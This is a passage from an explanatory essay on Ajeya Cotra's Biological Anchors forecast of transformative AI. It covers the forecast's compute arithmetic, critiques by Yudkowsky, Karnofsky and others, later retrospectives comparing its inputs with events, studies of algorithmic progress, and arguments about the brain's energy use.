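| 2031 | $8 billion | 2 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^28 | 21-fold | 10% |
| 2052 | $500 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 4 × 10^32 | 7,000-fold | 50% |
| 2100 | $2 trillion | 10^23 | 2 × 10^35 | Up to each anchor's limit | Almost 80% |

Each year's effective compute is the FLOP multiplied by the gain from algorithms, and the probability for the year is

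sum over the anchors of (weight × chance that the anchor's requirement is no more than that year's effective compute)

In 2031 the effective compute is about 4 × 10^29 FLOP. That is above the lifetime anchor's median but below the short-horizon one, so the 10 per cent probability for that year comes from most of the lifetime anchor's range and the low end of the others. By 2052 effective compute is about 3 × 10^36 FLOP, above four medians that together carry 65 per cent of the weight. The probability is lower than 65 per cent because each anchor is a wide range, with much of it above the median, and because limits on algorithmic progress keep the true effective compute below this figure. In 2100 the budget buys 2 × 10^35 FLOP before any gain from algorithms. A thousandfold gain would take effective compute past the long-horizon median too, so the only weight not covered by a median below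 that level would be the evolution anchor's and the 10 per cent assigned to "none of these".

Cotra rounded her median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. When she shared the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that its estimates were "very much in flux".

### How far the date moves

When Alexander changed several of the forecast's inputs at once, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He gave every anchor except the genome a 20 per cent weight, cut the spending limit to 0.1 per cent of GDP and lowered economic growth to 2 per cent. He also assumed that hardware prices would fall more slowly, halving every 3.5 years, and that algorithms would improve faster, halving the compute needed for training every 1.5 years.

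That test is less severe than it looks. Alexander's changes to the hardware and algorithm trends more than cancel out, because his trends together give 0.95 doublings a year, compared with about 0.8 for Cotra's. His weights also assign no probability to the case in which every anchor is too low.

Alexander was nervous that four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, even though their requirements were many orders of magnitude apart. Much of this agreement comes from the growth in the supply of compute. As long as budgets double every two years, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a thousandfold difference in the requirement moves the date by only eight years. In the simplified calculation, the short-horizon median becomes affordable in about 2035 and the medium-horizon median, which is 3,000 times larger, in about 2044. Almost any requirement in that range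 would give a date in the 2030s or 2040s, so the agreement is not independent evidence for any of the anchors.

The growth rates matter more, and Cotra spent less time on them. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster, objected in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* that she used single numbers for hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress, so the final probabilities left out her uncertainty about them. If budgets had stayed at $1 billion after 2025, for example, the median medium-horizon compute requirement would become affordable in about 2055 instead of 2044. The published range of dates is very wide, but it reflects only uncertainty about the compute requirement, which spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

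### A bound or a best guess

Cotra argued that a date for one route to transformative AI is informative even if developers take another route, because a cheaper route would only bring the date forward. This implies that her probabilities are too low, but a lack of data, training environments or testing could make them too high. She expected them to be too high for the first few years and, by about 2075, too low, so she treated them as a rough central estimate.

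Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, thought the forecast was more likely to be too late than too early. AI that falls short of transformative could still earn a lot of money, which would pay for larger training runs and better chips. Several specialised systems might also do together the work that Cotra assigned to one. He still kept his own dates close to hers, because he thought large claims carry a burden of proof.

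Karnofsky's bound on the date is probabilistic. He would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, because developers would by then be "swimming in compute" and would have had forty years to solve their other problems. Mild surprise would normally mean a probability of 60 to 65 per cent to him, but he lowers it to 50 because of the burden of proof.

| By | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
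|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | Two in three | One in three to 90% |

These ranges are wide enough to cover very different views about when AI will arrive, but they exclude the view that it almost certainly won't come this century, which Karnofsky most wanted to challenge. Cotra, who had a similar aim, told Filan that people tended to expect human-level AI either any day now or in about seventy years, and that her estimates gave them a reason to take the decades in between seriously.

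Yudkowsky replied that the bound holds only if the system Cotra described would work. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he called that assumption "not only tentative but probably false". He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to brain size would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. If he was right, the year in which someone could afford the training run would not be a latest date for AGI. The argument about cheaper routes doesn't answer this objection, because it assumes that the expensive route would work.

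Karnofsky answered that he would call a slightly modified version of the assumption "tentative and probably true". He was relying on something fairly close to the GPT design, with decades of further invention. So he and Yudkowsky disagreed about a probability more than about logic. Cotra gave 10 per cent to the case in which no anchor is enough. If someone gives it 60 per cent and shrinks the other weights in proportion, the probability for 2052 falls from 50 per cent to 22, and for 2100 from 78 to 35. Yudkowsky's own forecast would differ, because he expected a different method to succeed sooner.

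Cotra and Karnofsky have been closer to right about scaling than their critics. Models descended from GPT-3 are far more capable than it was, although developers have also changed how they train them. In his 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing this but judges that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible.

### Better algorithms and old ones

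Yudkowsky also criticized how Cotra handled algorithmic progress. If better methods halve the compute required every two to three years, methods became about fifty times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. A researcher using 2006 methods should therefore be able to match any 2021 AI with fifty times as much compute. He thought this was plainly false, because in 2006 researchers were just learning how to train networks with more than a few layers. He expected AGI to come from an approach that uses compute differently, which a steady percentage improvement can't represent.

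Alexander reports that Christiano replied with evidence from chess. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the compute the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a thousandfold. Hardware therefore looks much more important than software for reaching the 1995 standard of play. But software looks more important for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old programs don't reach it however much compute they get.

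This result supports Yudkowsky's argument more than Cotra's. Mark Xu, another participant, suggested that each algorithm has a range in which more compute improves it, and that new algorithms mostly extend the range. If he is right, past efficiency gains show how much less compute developers need for things they could already do. Cotra needed to know how fast the compute requirement would fall for something nobody had done, using a method that might not yet be able to do it with any amount of compute.

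### Whether six anchors are better than one

Yudkowsky thought that so much uncertainty was a reason to throw out the approach, and that presenting many alternative calculations would instead make readers trust the result more. Epoch AI, which has built a rival method, makes the milder complaint that the Biological Anchors approach has "numerous free variables".

Combining estimates helps when each has its own errors, since some will be too high and others too low. Cotra's anchors differ in useful ways. A forecaster using only the lifetime anchor would have expected transformative AI in the 2020s, while one using only the evolution anchor might not have expected it this century.

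But the anchors also share assumptions. All six depend directly or indirectly on an estimate of how much computation a nervous system does, which Cotra told Filan was her most important input, and all six assume that a large enough training run would produce the ability. If either assumption is wrong, all six estimates are wrong, and reweighting them won't fix the error. Only the 10 per cent assigned to "none of these" allows for that, and Cotra chose that figure by judgement.

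### Platt's law

Yudkowsky was also suspicious because Cotra, writing in 2020, had arrived at about 2050. The writer Charles Platt had joked that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away, and Yudkowsky wondered which adjustable inputs had let her match that number so exactly.

Alexander showed how easily this can happen with an invented Victorian scientist, who observes that the Moon travels through space and concludes that a ship will do so once it is as large as the Moon. The largest ship in 1858 is about 200 metres long. Using a poor estimate of the Moon's size, 350 kilometres, and a doubling time of 18 years for ship length, the scientist predicts spaceships in 2052. Alexander chose the numbers to get that year. He conceded that compute is more plausibly relevant than ship length, since with unlimited compute one could rerun evolution or search every possible game of Go.

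Platt's law describes past forecasts only roughly. Moravec's 1988 forecast, as Yudkowsky read it, looked 22 years ahead, and in 2001 Kurzweil also predicted a brain-equivalent $1,000 computer in 22 years. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge said "within thirty years" in 1993, but he knew of the law and may have been joking.

Barnett compared the law with AI Impacts' collection of predictions. He drew a line thirty years after the date of each forecast and thought it fitted well enough for a half-serious law. Karnofsky disagreed, expecting a proper trend line to put a 2020 forecast more than thirty years out. Barnett fitted one and found that Karnofsky was right. He then removed every prediction later than 2100, a cut-off he admitted was arbitrary, because a few extreme values can shift a trend line a lot. The fit improved, and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. But removing only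 the most distant predictions makes the rest closer on average, so the improvement is weak support for the law.

Karnofsky replied that the method does not lead automatically to thirty years. His own median was forty years away, and he knew people who had studied the same report and expected AI within fifteen. He also argued, as he had in defending Moravec, that a forecast of "a few decades" is not wrong just because others have said the same, since many of them may turn out to have been reasonable.

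The second part is stronger than the first. People who get different dates from the same report may have started with different expectations, which is close to what Yudkowsky suspected. A better test is whether a forecaster's date keeps moving later as the years pass. In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, eighteen years away, whereas Platt's law would have put it thirty years away, in 2052.

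## How the report's inputs compared with events

Cotra stated most of her assumptions as growth rates, so anyone can compare them with what has happened since 2020. Alexander did this in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He concluded that she was right about nearly everything except algorithmic progress, and that this mistake alone made her date about twenty years too late.

| Input | What Cotra assumed | What happened |
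|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training run in 2025 | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Budget for the largest run | $1 billion in 2025, then 1.41-fold growth a year | Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.32-fold growth a year | 1.49-fold growth a year since 2023 |
| Gain from algorithms | 1.26-fold to 1.41-fold a year | Threefold a year in Alexander's comparison, up to 60-fold in others |

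### Spending and hardware

Cotra expected a $1 billion training run in 2025, which would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP at her expected price of 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. xAI trained Grok 4, released that year, with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so her figure was about 20 per cent too low. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. GPT-3, the most advanced model when she wrote, was trained with about 10^23 FLOP, so training compute rose about 5,000-fold in five years.

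Her assumption that budgets would slow to one doubling every two years after 2025 looks less accurate. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These are company totals, so they don't give the size of any single training run. But training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, by Epoch AI's count, and Cotra's slowdown would have been a sharp break from that trend.

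Alexander adds a factor that Cotra ignored, the length of training runs. A developer who trains for six months gets twice the compute from the same chips as one who trains for three. Epoch AI estimates how quickly runs have been getting longer from 38 models released since 2020. This can't continue indefinitely, because a developer who starts a very long run is stuck with chips and methods that will be out of date before it ends. The omission barely affects Cotra's calculation, since she budgets in dollars and a longer run costs more.

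### Davidson's model and its update

In Cotra's forecast, nothing that AI does before the final training run affects the date. The researcher Tom Davidson dropped this simplification in a 2023 model of AI "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from doing some of the world's work to doing all of it. He still measured progress in effective compute, and matched each level to the share of work tasks that AI could do. As that share rises, AI does more of the research on chips and algorithms, which makes effective compute grow faster. By default, he assumed that automating all tasks would require 10^36 FLOP with 2022 methods. Alexander reports that the feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

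In 2025 John Crox put newer numbers into Davidson's model, whose original date he gives as about 2040. Using Epoch AI's data, he raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold. He also lowered the effective compute required to automate all tasks to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude below the original. To get this figure, he estimated that the models of late 2024 could do about 2.5 per cent of the tasks in AI research, then extrapolated from their effective compute using Davidson's assumption that automating all tasks takes six orders of magnitude more than automating 1 per cent.

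| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox settled on about 2030 after allowing for growth to slow. Alexander cites this result as what the model gives "with Epoch's numbers", but changing the growth rates alone moves the forecast only to 2034. The rest of the change comes from replacing the brain-based requirement with one Crox derived from what AI could already do, the kind of evidence Cotra had avoided.

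### Two baselines

The two retrospectives also disagree about how fast effective compute was supposed to grow. Crox's 2.5-fold follows from Davidson's default settings, in which

- the world economy grows 3 per cent a year, the share of it spent on chips 19 per cent, and the share of chips used for training 55 per cent, so physical compute grows 1.03 × 1.19 × 1.55 = 1.9-fold;
- research on software grows about 19 per cent a year, and each doubling of research gives 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so algorithms improve about 1.24-fold.

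The product is nearly 2.4, and slow improvement in hardware brings it to about 2.5.

Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold growth a year. He puts their rate for algorithms at about 1.3, close to Crox's figure, which leaves 2.8-fold growth a year for physical compute. The disagreement is therefore almost entirely about physical compute. Cotra assumed that spending would rise rapidly up to 2025 and much more slowly afterwards, which may partly explain the difference, because an average that includes the early years is higher. Her assumptions for the later years multiply to about 2.5. But Alexander also gives 3.6 as the measured growth of physical compute, before any gain from algorithms, so he may have attributed that figure to Cotra and Davidson by mistake.

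How much of the forecast's error came from the algorithmic figure depends on the choice of baseline. Alexander describes the gap between 2020 levels and the requirement as twelve orders of magnitude. Starting from 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year would close it in 12 / log(3.6), or 21.6 years, in about 2042. Growth of 10.7-fold, the rate he says actually occurred, would close it in 11.7 years, in about 2032. Growth of 2.5-fold would take 30 years, until 2050, which is much closer to the date Cotra gave.

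The next table corrects one input at a time. The measured rates are 3.6-fold for physical compute and threefold for algorithms.

| Assumed growth | Years with no correction | Correcting algorithms only | Correcting physical compute only | Correcting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 21.6 | 13.1 | 17.9 | 11.7 |
| 2.5-fold | 30.2 | 15.4 | 18.5 | 11.7 |

With Alexander's baseline, correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress accounts for most of the change in the forecast. With Crox's, that correction shortens the timeline by about 15 years and correcting the estimate of physical compute shortens it by about 12, so both estimates had large errors in the same direction.

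### One study of image classifiers

Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image classifiers released from 2012 to 2019 and stopped training each one when it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the best-known classifier of 2012. Across the six models that formed the trend, the compute needed halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold efficiency gain a year.

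Alexander's retrospective quotes Cotra's two other pieces of evidence. Between 1996 and 2017, the time software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems halved every 13 months. Christiano also told Cotra that an older survey by Grace, covering six fields, suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

She then chose a slower rate than the classifiers had shown, with the compute requirement halving every two to three years. Many researchers had worked directly on those narrow benchmarks, but nobody could work directly on reducing the compute needed to train a transformative model that didn't exist yet. That model might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement.

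Cotra acknowledged that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. She expected many readers to want a different estimate.

Her adjustment explains less than a third of the error, measured in orders of magnitude. If she had used the 16-month halving time unchanged, her rate would still have been 1.7 instead of 3. Alexander argues that matching AlexNet was no longer hard by 2019 and researchers had already found most of the easy improvements, while progress at the frontier was faster because more remained to be found.

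### Two criticisms in hindsight

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model added little to its assumption that Moore's law would continue. If compute keeps getting cheaper for long enough, somebody can eventually afford any requirement, even a rerun of evolution. This criticism has held up badly for her median date, because cheaper hardware accounts for only about a sixth of the 10.7-fold yearly growth, measured in orders of magnitude. Spending and algorithms account for most of the rest. The criticism applies better to her later dates, because once budgets reach their limit of 1 per cent of GDP, the forecast depends on chips and algorithms improving for decades more.

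Nostalgebraist also remarked, almost in passing, that the forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers. He complained that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". Alexander thinks this remark turned out to matter more than the main argument, and the tables above support this view.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed, although he had two more years of data. He also thought the model was overconfident because it treated the halving times for hardware prices and algorithms as fixed numbers, which Barnett had also objected to. The record supports them both, since Cotra's model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to a date as early as the median forecast of early 2026. Varying the algorithmic rate from 1.3 to 3, without changing any anchor, would have given waits from 21.6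 down to 13.1 years. Cotra still wouldn't have known which rate was right, but she would have seen that the question deserved more of her time.

### What the algorithmic figure measures

The threefold rate in Alexander's comparison goes back to a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Newer estimates are often much higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a rate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. Like many such estimates, it fits a line through the models that set records for efficiency.

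One reader of the LessWrong version objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 were largely responsible for the result. Their developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the models that followed looked like huge improvements. In an extreme case given by Epoch AI, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If compute fell fivefold every month, the saving would reach 240-million-fold in a year.

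Part of the spread comes from measuring different things. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text after pre-training, the main stage of training. MIRI's estimate uses scores on tests of ability and includes the later stages, in which developers train models to follow instructions and to reason. It also measures how little compute a developer needs to repeat what another has done, whereas Cotra needed to know how fast the compute requirement was falling for something nobody had done.

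Catching up can take little compute because a small model can learn from a large one's output, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the language model BERT and took 3 per cent as much compute to train. This is a thirtyfold gain in efficiency only if the comparison excludes the compute used to train BERT, which had to be trained first.

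In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data, but admits that he offers no detailed evidence. Epoch AI finds the argument plausible, partly because leading developers spend billions of dollars on data, but isn't convinced that the numbers support it. Some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

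Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), separates several kinds of improvement. Better learning algorithms are only one. Others let models handle longer texts, make fuller use of a particular chip, or supply better data. Training a model to reason at length is different again, because it adds an ability and is hard to express as a saving. Byrnes tests his account on nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold saving in seven years. He suggests this breakdown:

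| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software better fitted to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |
| Product | 600 |

These factors are guesses that Byrnes chose to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. Still, they show how much a single "algorithmic" figure can hide. The factors other than hardware multiply to 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, while learning algorithms alone give less than 1.3-fold a year.

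Byrnes estimates that, after the Transformer arrived, learning algorithms improved less than tenfold between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30 per cent a year. Cotra assumed about the same rate. If he is right, her rate was reasonable for learning algorithms in the narrow sense but far too low for all the progress it had to represent in her model.

Byrnes also warns against counting the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and delays in moving data between them cut the share of peak speed it achieves from 60 to 40 per cent. Its engineers then get the share back to 60. They could call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic improvement, but a forecaster who multiplies it by the growth in chips would count it twice, because using that growth already assumes that the new chips work as well as the old ones. Byrnes suspects that something like this lies behind a guess of fourfold a year by Dario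 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years.

Byrnes acknowledges that he has no experience training language models, and readers challenged him. One listed over a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that he had hardly considered, including a training method called Muon that may be worth a factor of two by itself. Byrnes first put the gain since the Transformer at three- to fivefold, then raised it to tenfold after such comments. Another reader doubted that anyone can divide the credit between data and algorithms. For example, a collection of maths problems with checkable answers and the method for training on them are each useless without the other.

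### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from the switch from LSTMs, gives a total of 21.7-fold, but the actual difference between a modern Transformer and an LSTM was 7.9-fold. The improvements overlapped, so a forecaster who multiplies published gains will get too high a number.

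Unlike the others, two changes became more valuable as compute increased: the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and a correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. The 2020 recipe, known as Kaplan scaling, put too much compute into model size. The Chinchilla recipe of 2022 increases model size and data in equal proportion. The earlier mistake wasted little compute in small runs and more in large ones, which may be why it took two years to find.

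Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The first two changes account for 88 per cent of the total, measured in orders of magnitude. The total is about a sixth of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain, and better data or untested inventions might explain the difference. For a small run of 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period could be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in a decade.

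This means that a measured yearly rate of algorithmic progress can partly reflect growth in compute. Suppose developers switched to Transformers in 2018, invented nothing afterwards and kept building larger models. As Byrnes points out, efficiency measured against LSTMs would still appear to rise every year, because each larger run gets more out of the same invention. Multiplying growth in compute by growth in algorithms treats them as separate causes, but in this case growth in compute produces both. If spending on compute slowed, measured algorithmic progress would slow too, and the forecast would be too early because it had overestimated both.

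The numbers depend heavily on extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Epoch AI, describing the same experiments earlier in 2026, gave a gain of over 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP. The true gap might be smaller, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, which might have done better with more tuning. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also found that some inventions help mainly in large runs, and put the Transformer's advantage there at 10-fold to 50-fold.

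### Could old methods match new results?

The same experiments partly test a claim by Yudkowsky. Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress implies that old methods should match new results with only a modest multiple of the compute, and Yudkowsky claims they can't.

Yudkowsky was right that old methods would need more than a modest multiple of compute to catch up with new ones. If the compute needed for a given result halves every 2.5 years, a method from 2012 should need 21 times as much as one from 2023. Gundlach and colleagues used a type of LSTM that was available in 2012. It already needed 29 times as much in their small experiments, and about 77 times as much at 2017 amounts of compute. By extrapolation to 2023, the whole set of old methods would need about 3,360 times as much.

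He was wrong if he meant that no amount of compute would be enough. In these experiments the LSTM kept improving as it got more compute, only more slowly. On that evidence, a large enough multiple of compute would reach any given level of performance, but the multiple keeps rising as the target gets harder. Xu similarly suggests that new algorithms mostly extend the range in which compute helps, though the LSTM's gains seem to shrink gradually instead of stopping.

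The test is limited because its LSTM design is newer than the methods of 2006, which were Yudkowsky's example. Some older methods may also fail outright at scale. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer with a simple older form of gradient descent when it learned from more than 128 examples at a time. But another group has since made that method perform almost as well as the modern one by choosing the settings carefully, so a failure may only mean that nobody has found the right settings.

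The experiments also measured how well models predict text. An LSTM that matched a modern model at prediction would still lack the later training that teaches models to reason. By one estimate, that training improves a model as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would, but the model then costs much more to run.

### One wrong input, or a hidden mechanism

Alexander thinks Cotra's model was sound but had one wrong input, which she had openly marked as weak. AI improved mainly through compute, as she expected, and the improvement was smooth. Yudkowsky had expected a change of approach that nobody could express as a multiple of compute, and Alexander doesn't think one has happened. The closest candidate is the arrival around 2024 of models that reason at length before answering, but a tenfold gain from them would equal only about one year's growth in effective compute at the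 rate Alexander measures.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the method was unsound. An estimate built from five guesses, each wrong by about a factor of two, is typically off by less than a factor of five because some errors cancel. But this requires the forecaster to understand each quantity well enough to guess it that closely. Cotra's error was also in a growth rate, so it compounded. Assuming that algorithms improve by a factor of 1.3 a year instead of 3 makes the estimate of effective compute about 4,000 times too low after ten years.

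The reply also rejects Alexander's point that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. It imagines an economist who forecasts 2.5 per cent growth but gives a 10 per cent chance to the Second Coming and another 10 per cent to aliens sharing their technology. Those cancel out too, but a prime minister would stop trusting the other 80 per cent of the forecast. The comparison, which the reply concedes is hyperbolic, is unfair to the evolution anchor, because evolution did produce intelligence. The argument from reasoning models is stronger. GPT-5 used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Developers had found that they could also improve a model's abilities by using more compute while it runs, and Cotra's model had no input for that.

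One commenter on the reply suspects that an organisation can always get a long report with a conclusion that doesn't shock it. On this view, a higher rate of algorithmic progress would only have led to a compensating change elsewhere in the report. That is hard to test. Cotra had few studies of algorithmic progress to choose from, and even the one she relied on would have given too slow a rate without any adjustment.

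Alexander's reading is strongest on the supply of compute, where Cotra extended a trend in money and chips and was almost exactly right for 2025. It is weaker on algorithms, because the model gives a sensible date only with the right rate of progress from a very wide range, and Cotra could not have looked up "the correct value" as a single number. With threefold progress a year, the gap of twelve orders of magnitude closes in about 2032. With Epoch AI's current best guess of tenfold, and fivefold annual growth in compute, it closes in early 2027. The ends of Epoch AI's 80 per cent interval, twofold and fiftyfold, give 2032 and 2025. Recent progress may be faster than the average since 2020, which would push these dates later.

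Her algorithmic input had to represent every way researchers make compute more useful, including new architectures, better data and training for reasoning. These make up most of how compute becomes ability. The second reading is more accurate on this point, because her model combined them all into one rate, and she spent less effort on that rate than on any other input.

Events have not yet tested the requirement itself under either reading. At Alexander's measured rate, effective compute has covered about half of the twelve orders of magnitude since 2020. He says the anchors match how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go, but that is an impression. Alexander uses Crox's date to show that the corrected model works, but Crox had already replaced the requirement with one based on what AI could do in 2024.

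## What the brain's 20 watts do and do not imply

Cotra's anchors all depend on how much computation nervous systems do. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky questions whether that quantity matters by making the same kind of forecast from the brain's energy use. His argument has four steps:

1. A human brain runs on about 20 watts.
2. Nobody would conclude that AGI will also need about 20 watts, and will arrive once people can supply a computer with that much power.
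3. If matching the brain's use of a resource were a valid way to forecast AGI, it would be as valid for energy as for computation.
4. It fails for energy, so it isn't valid in general, and anyone who applies it to computation has to give a separate reason.

ENIAC, an early electronic computer completed in 1945, drew about 150 kilowatts, far more than the brain's 20 watts. A forecaster who expected AGI once computers matched the brain's power use would therefore have predicted it by 1945.

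An obvious objection is that computers use energy very differently from brains. Yudkowsky answers that AGI will use computation very differently too, and that people see the problem with energy only because they know how brains and computers use it. Neurons pump ions (charged atoms) through their membranes using energy from ATP, a molecule the body makes from food, while a chip's transistors switch an electric current on and off. Nobody knows in similar detail how a brain uses computation, or how the first AGI will. Yudkowsky expects that learning almost any such detail would make comparing their computation look futile too.

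Comparing brains and computers by energy use looks unsound, because a total in watts is a poor measure of how much thinking or calculating gets done. A brain working on a task uses only 5 per cent more energy than a resting one, according to Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025). *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* attributes just 0.1 of the brain's 20 watts to computation in the cortex, and 3.5 watts to sending signals over long distances. Computers also use a lot of energy to move information. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) gives an example in which fetching two numbers from memory takes about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

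### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky replied by listing the conditions under which he would take a forecast based on power seriously. The table applies those conditions to power and to compute, as of his 2021 reply.

| Condition | Power | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| The measure leaves out waste and counts only what contributes to computing | No | Roughly |
| AI gets systematically better as it uses more | Only because more power can run more computation | Yes |
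| AI has only just come within a few orders of magnitude of the brain | No, computers passed 20 watts in the 1940s | Yes, by Carlsmith's estimate |
| AI is just starting to succeed at tasks like vision and speech recognition | Yes, but decades after passing the brain's power | Yes, at about the right time |
| AI seemed insect-like when it used about as much as an insect | No | Disputed |
| No other measure does the same job better | No, compute does | Yes |

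He chose vision and speech recognition because they probably mattered in evolution and nobody had found a way to program them with explicit rules. If power met all six conditions, he would want to see a forecast based on it, though only as one tool among several. He also thinks scientists are more likely to come close to the brain's efficiency in using computation, which depends on software, than in using power, which depends on hardware.

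Karnofsky's reply disputes the third step by denying that energy and computation are equally good candidates. This denial supplies the separate reason that the fourth step requires. He doesn't defend 20 watts as an anchor or claim that comparing resources works in general. Yudkowsky's argument refutes only the general rule, so it can't show that Karnofsky's reason is bad.

AI has kept improving since 2021 as developers used more compute, which supports part of Karnofsky's case. This shows that more compute helps, but it doesn't show how much is enough. The insect condition most directly tests whether equal compute gives equal abilities, and the comparison of Moravec's van with a housefly is evidence that it doesn't. So Karnofsky has a good reason to track compute, but a weaker one to treat the amount the brain uses as the requirement.

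### Forecasts that did start from energy

Some people have argued that AGI is far away because the brain uses only 20 watts, but nobody has predicted early AGI from that figure.

In 2015, the physicist Lawrence Krauss based an AI timeline on the brain's energy use. He said that a computer with the brain's storage and processing power would need more than 10 terawatts (10^13 watts), while a brain needs about 10 watts. Closing a gap of 10^12 takes about 40 doublings in energy efficiency, or 120 years at three years per doubling.

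Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, replied that efficiency had been doubling every 1.57 years, which cuts Krauss's wait to 63 years. He also calculated that the 10 terawatts would run 4 × 10^20 operations per second at 25 nanojoules per operation, his estimate for the average computer then in use. That speed is well above most estimates for the brain. With Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15, the energy problem largely disappears, since a single H100 has that peak speed and Nvidia rates it at up to 700 watts.

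Krauss also assumed that AI has to wait until computers are as energy-efficient as brains, a mistake like Moravec's about the $1,000 computer. A company will run a machine that uses far more power than a person if the machine's work is worth more than the electricity.

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, reached an even more pessimistic conclusion. They started from a detailed simulation of 10 million neurons of mouse cortex, which used 270 kilowatts. Scaled up to a human brain, it would need 2.7 gigawatts. They concluded that a brain, which they put at 12 watts, is 9 × 10^8 times as efficient as a computer, although dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives only about 2 × 10^8. The simulation also ran 30,000 times slower than real life, so they multiplied by that too and got 2.7 × 10^13. Their formula for a superintelligence is

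power needed = 12 watts × 2.7 × 10^13 × number of people to outperform × 3

The final 3 reflects how much larger a human brain is than a chimpanzee's. To outperform one person, the machine would need about 10^15 watts, around 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. To outperform all eight billion people together, it would need 8 × 10^24 watts, or about 2 per cent of the Sun's output.

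These totals assume that an intelligent machine must do as much computation as a detailed simulation of brain cells. Stiefel and Coggan defend this by comparing it to pulling a cart, which takes the same work over a given distance whether an ox or a car does it. That work can be defined independently of what pulls the cart, but nobody has a definition of the computation needed for intelligence that is independent of how the brain does it. Stiefel and Coggan are therefore assuming the point that Yudkowsky disputes.

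### Landauer's limit

Physics does set a minimum energy for erasing information. Before a computer erases a bit, its memory may hold a 0 or a 1. Afterwards it holds a 0 in either case, so two possible states have become one. The second law of thermodynamics allows this only if disorder increases somewhere else, which means the memory has to release some heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated the minimum:

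energy to erase one bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. Body temperature is 310 kelvins, so the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A watt is a joule per second, which gives

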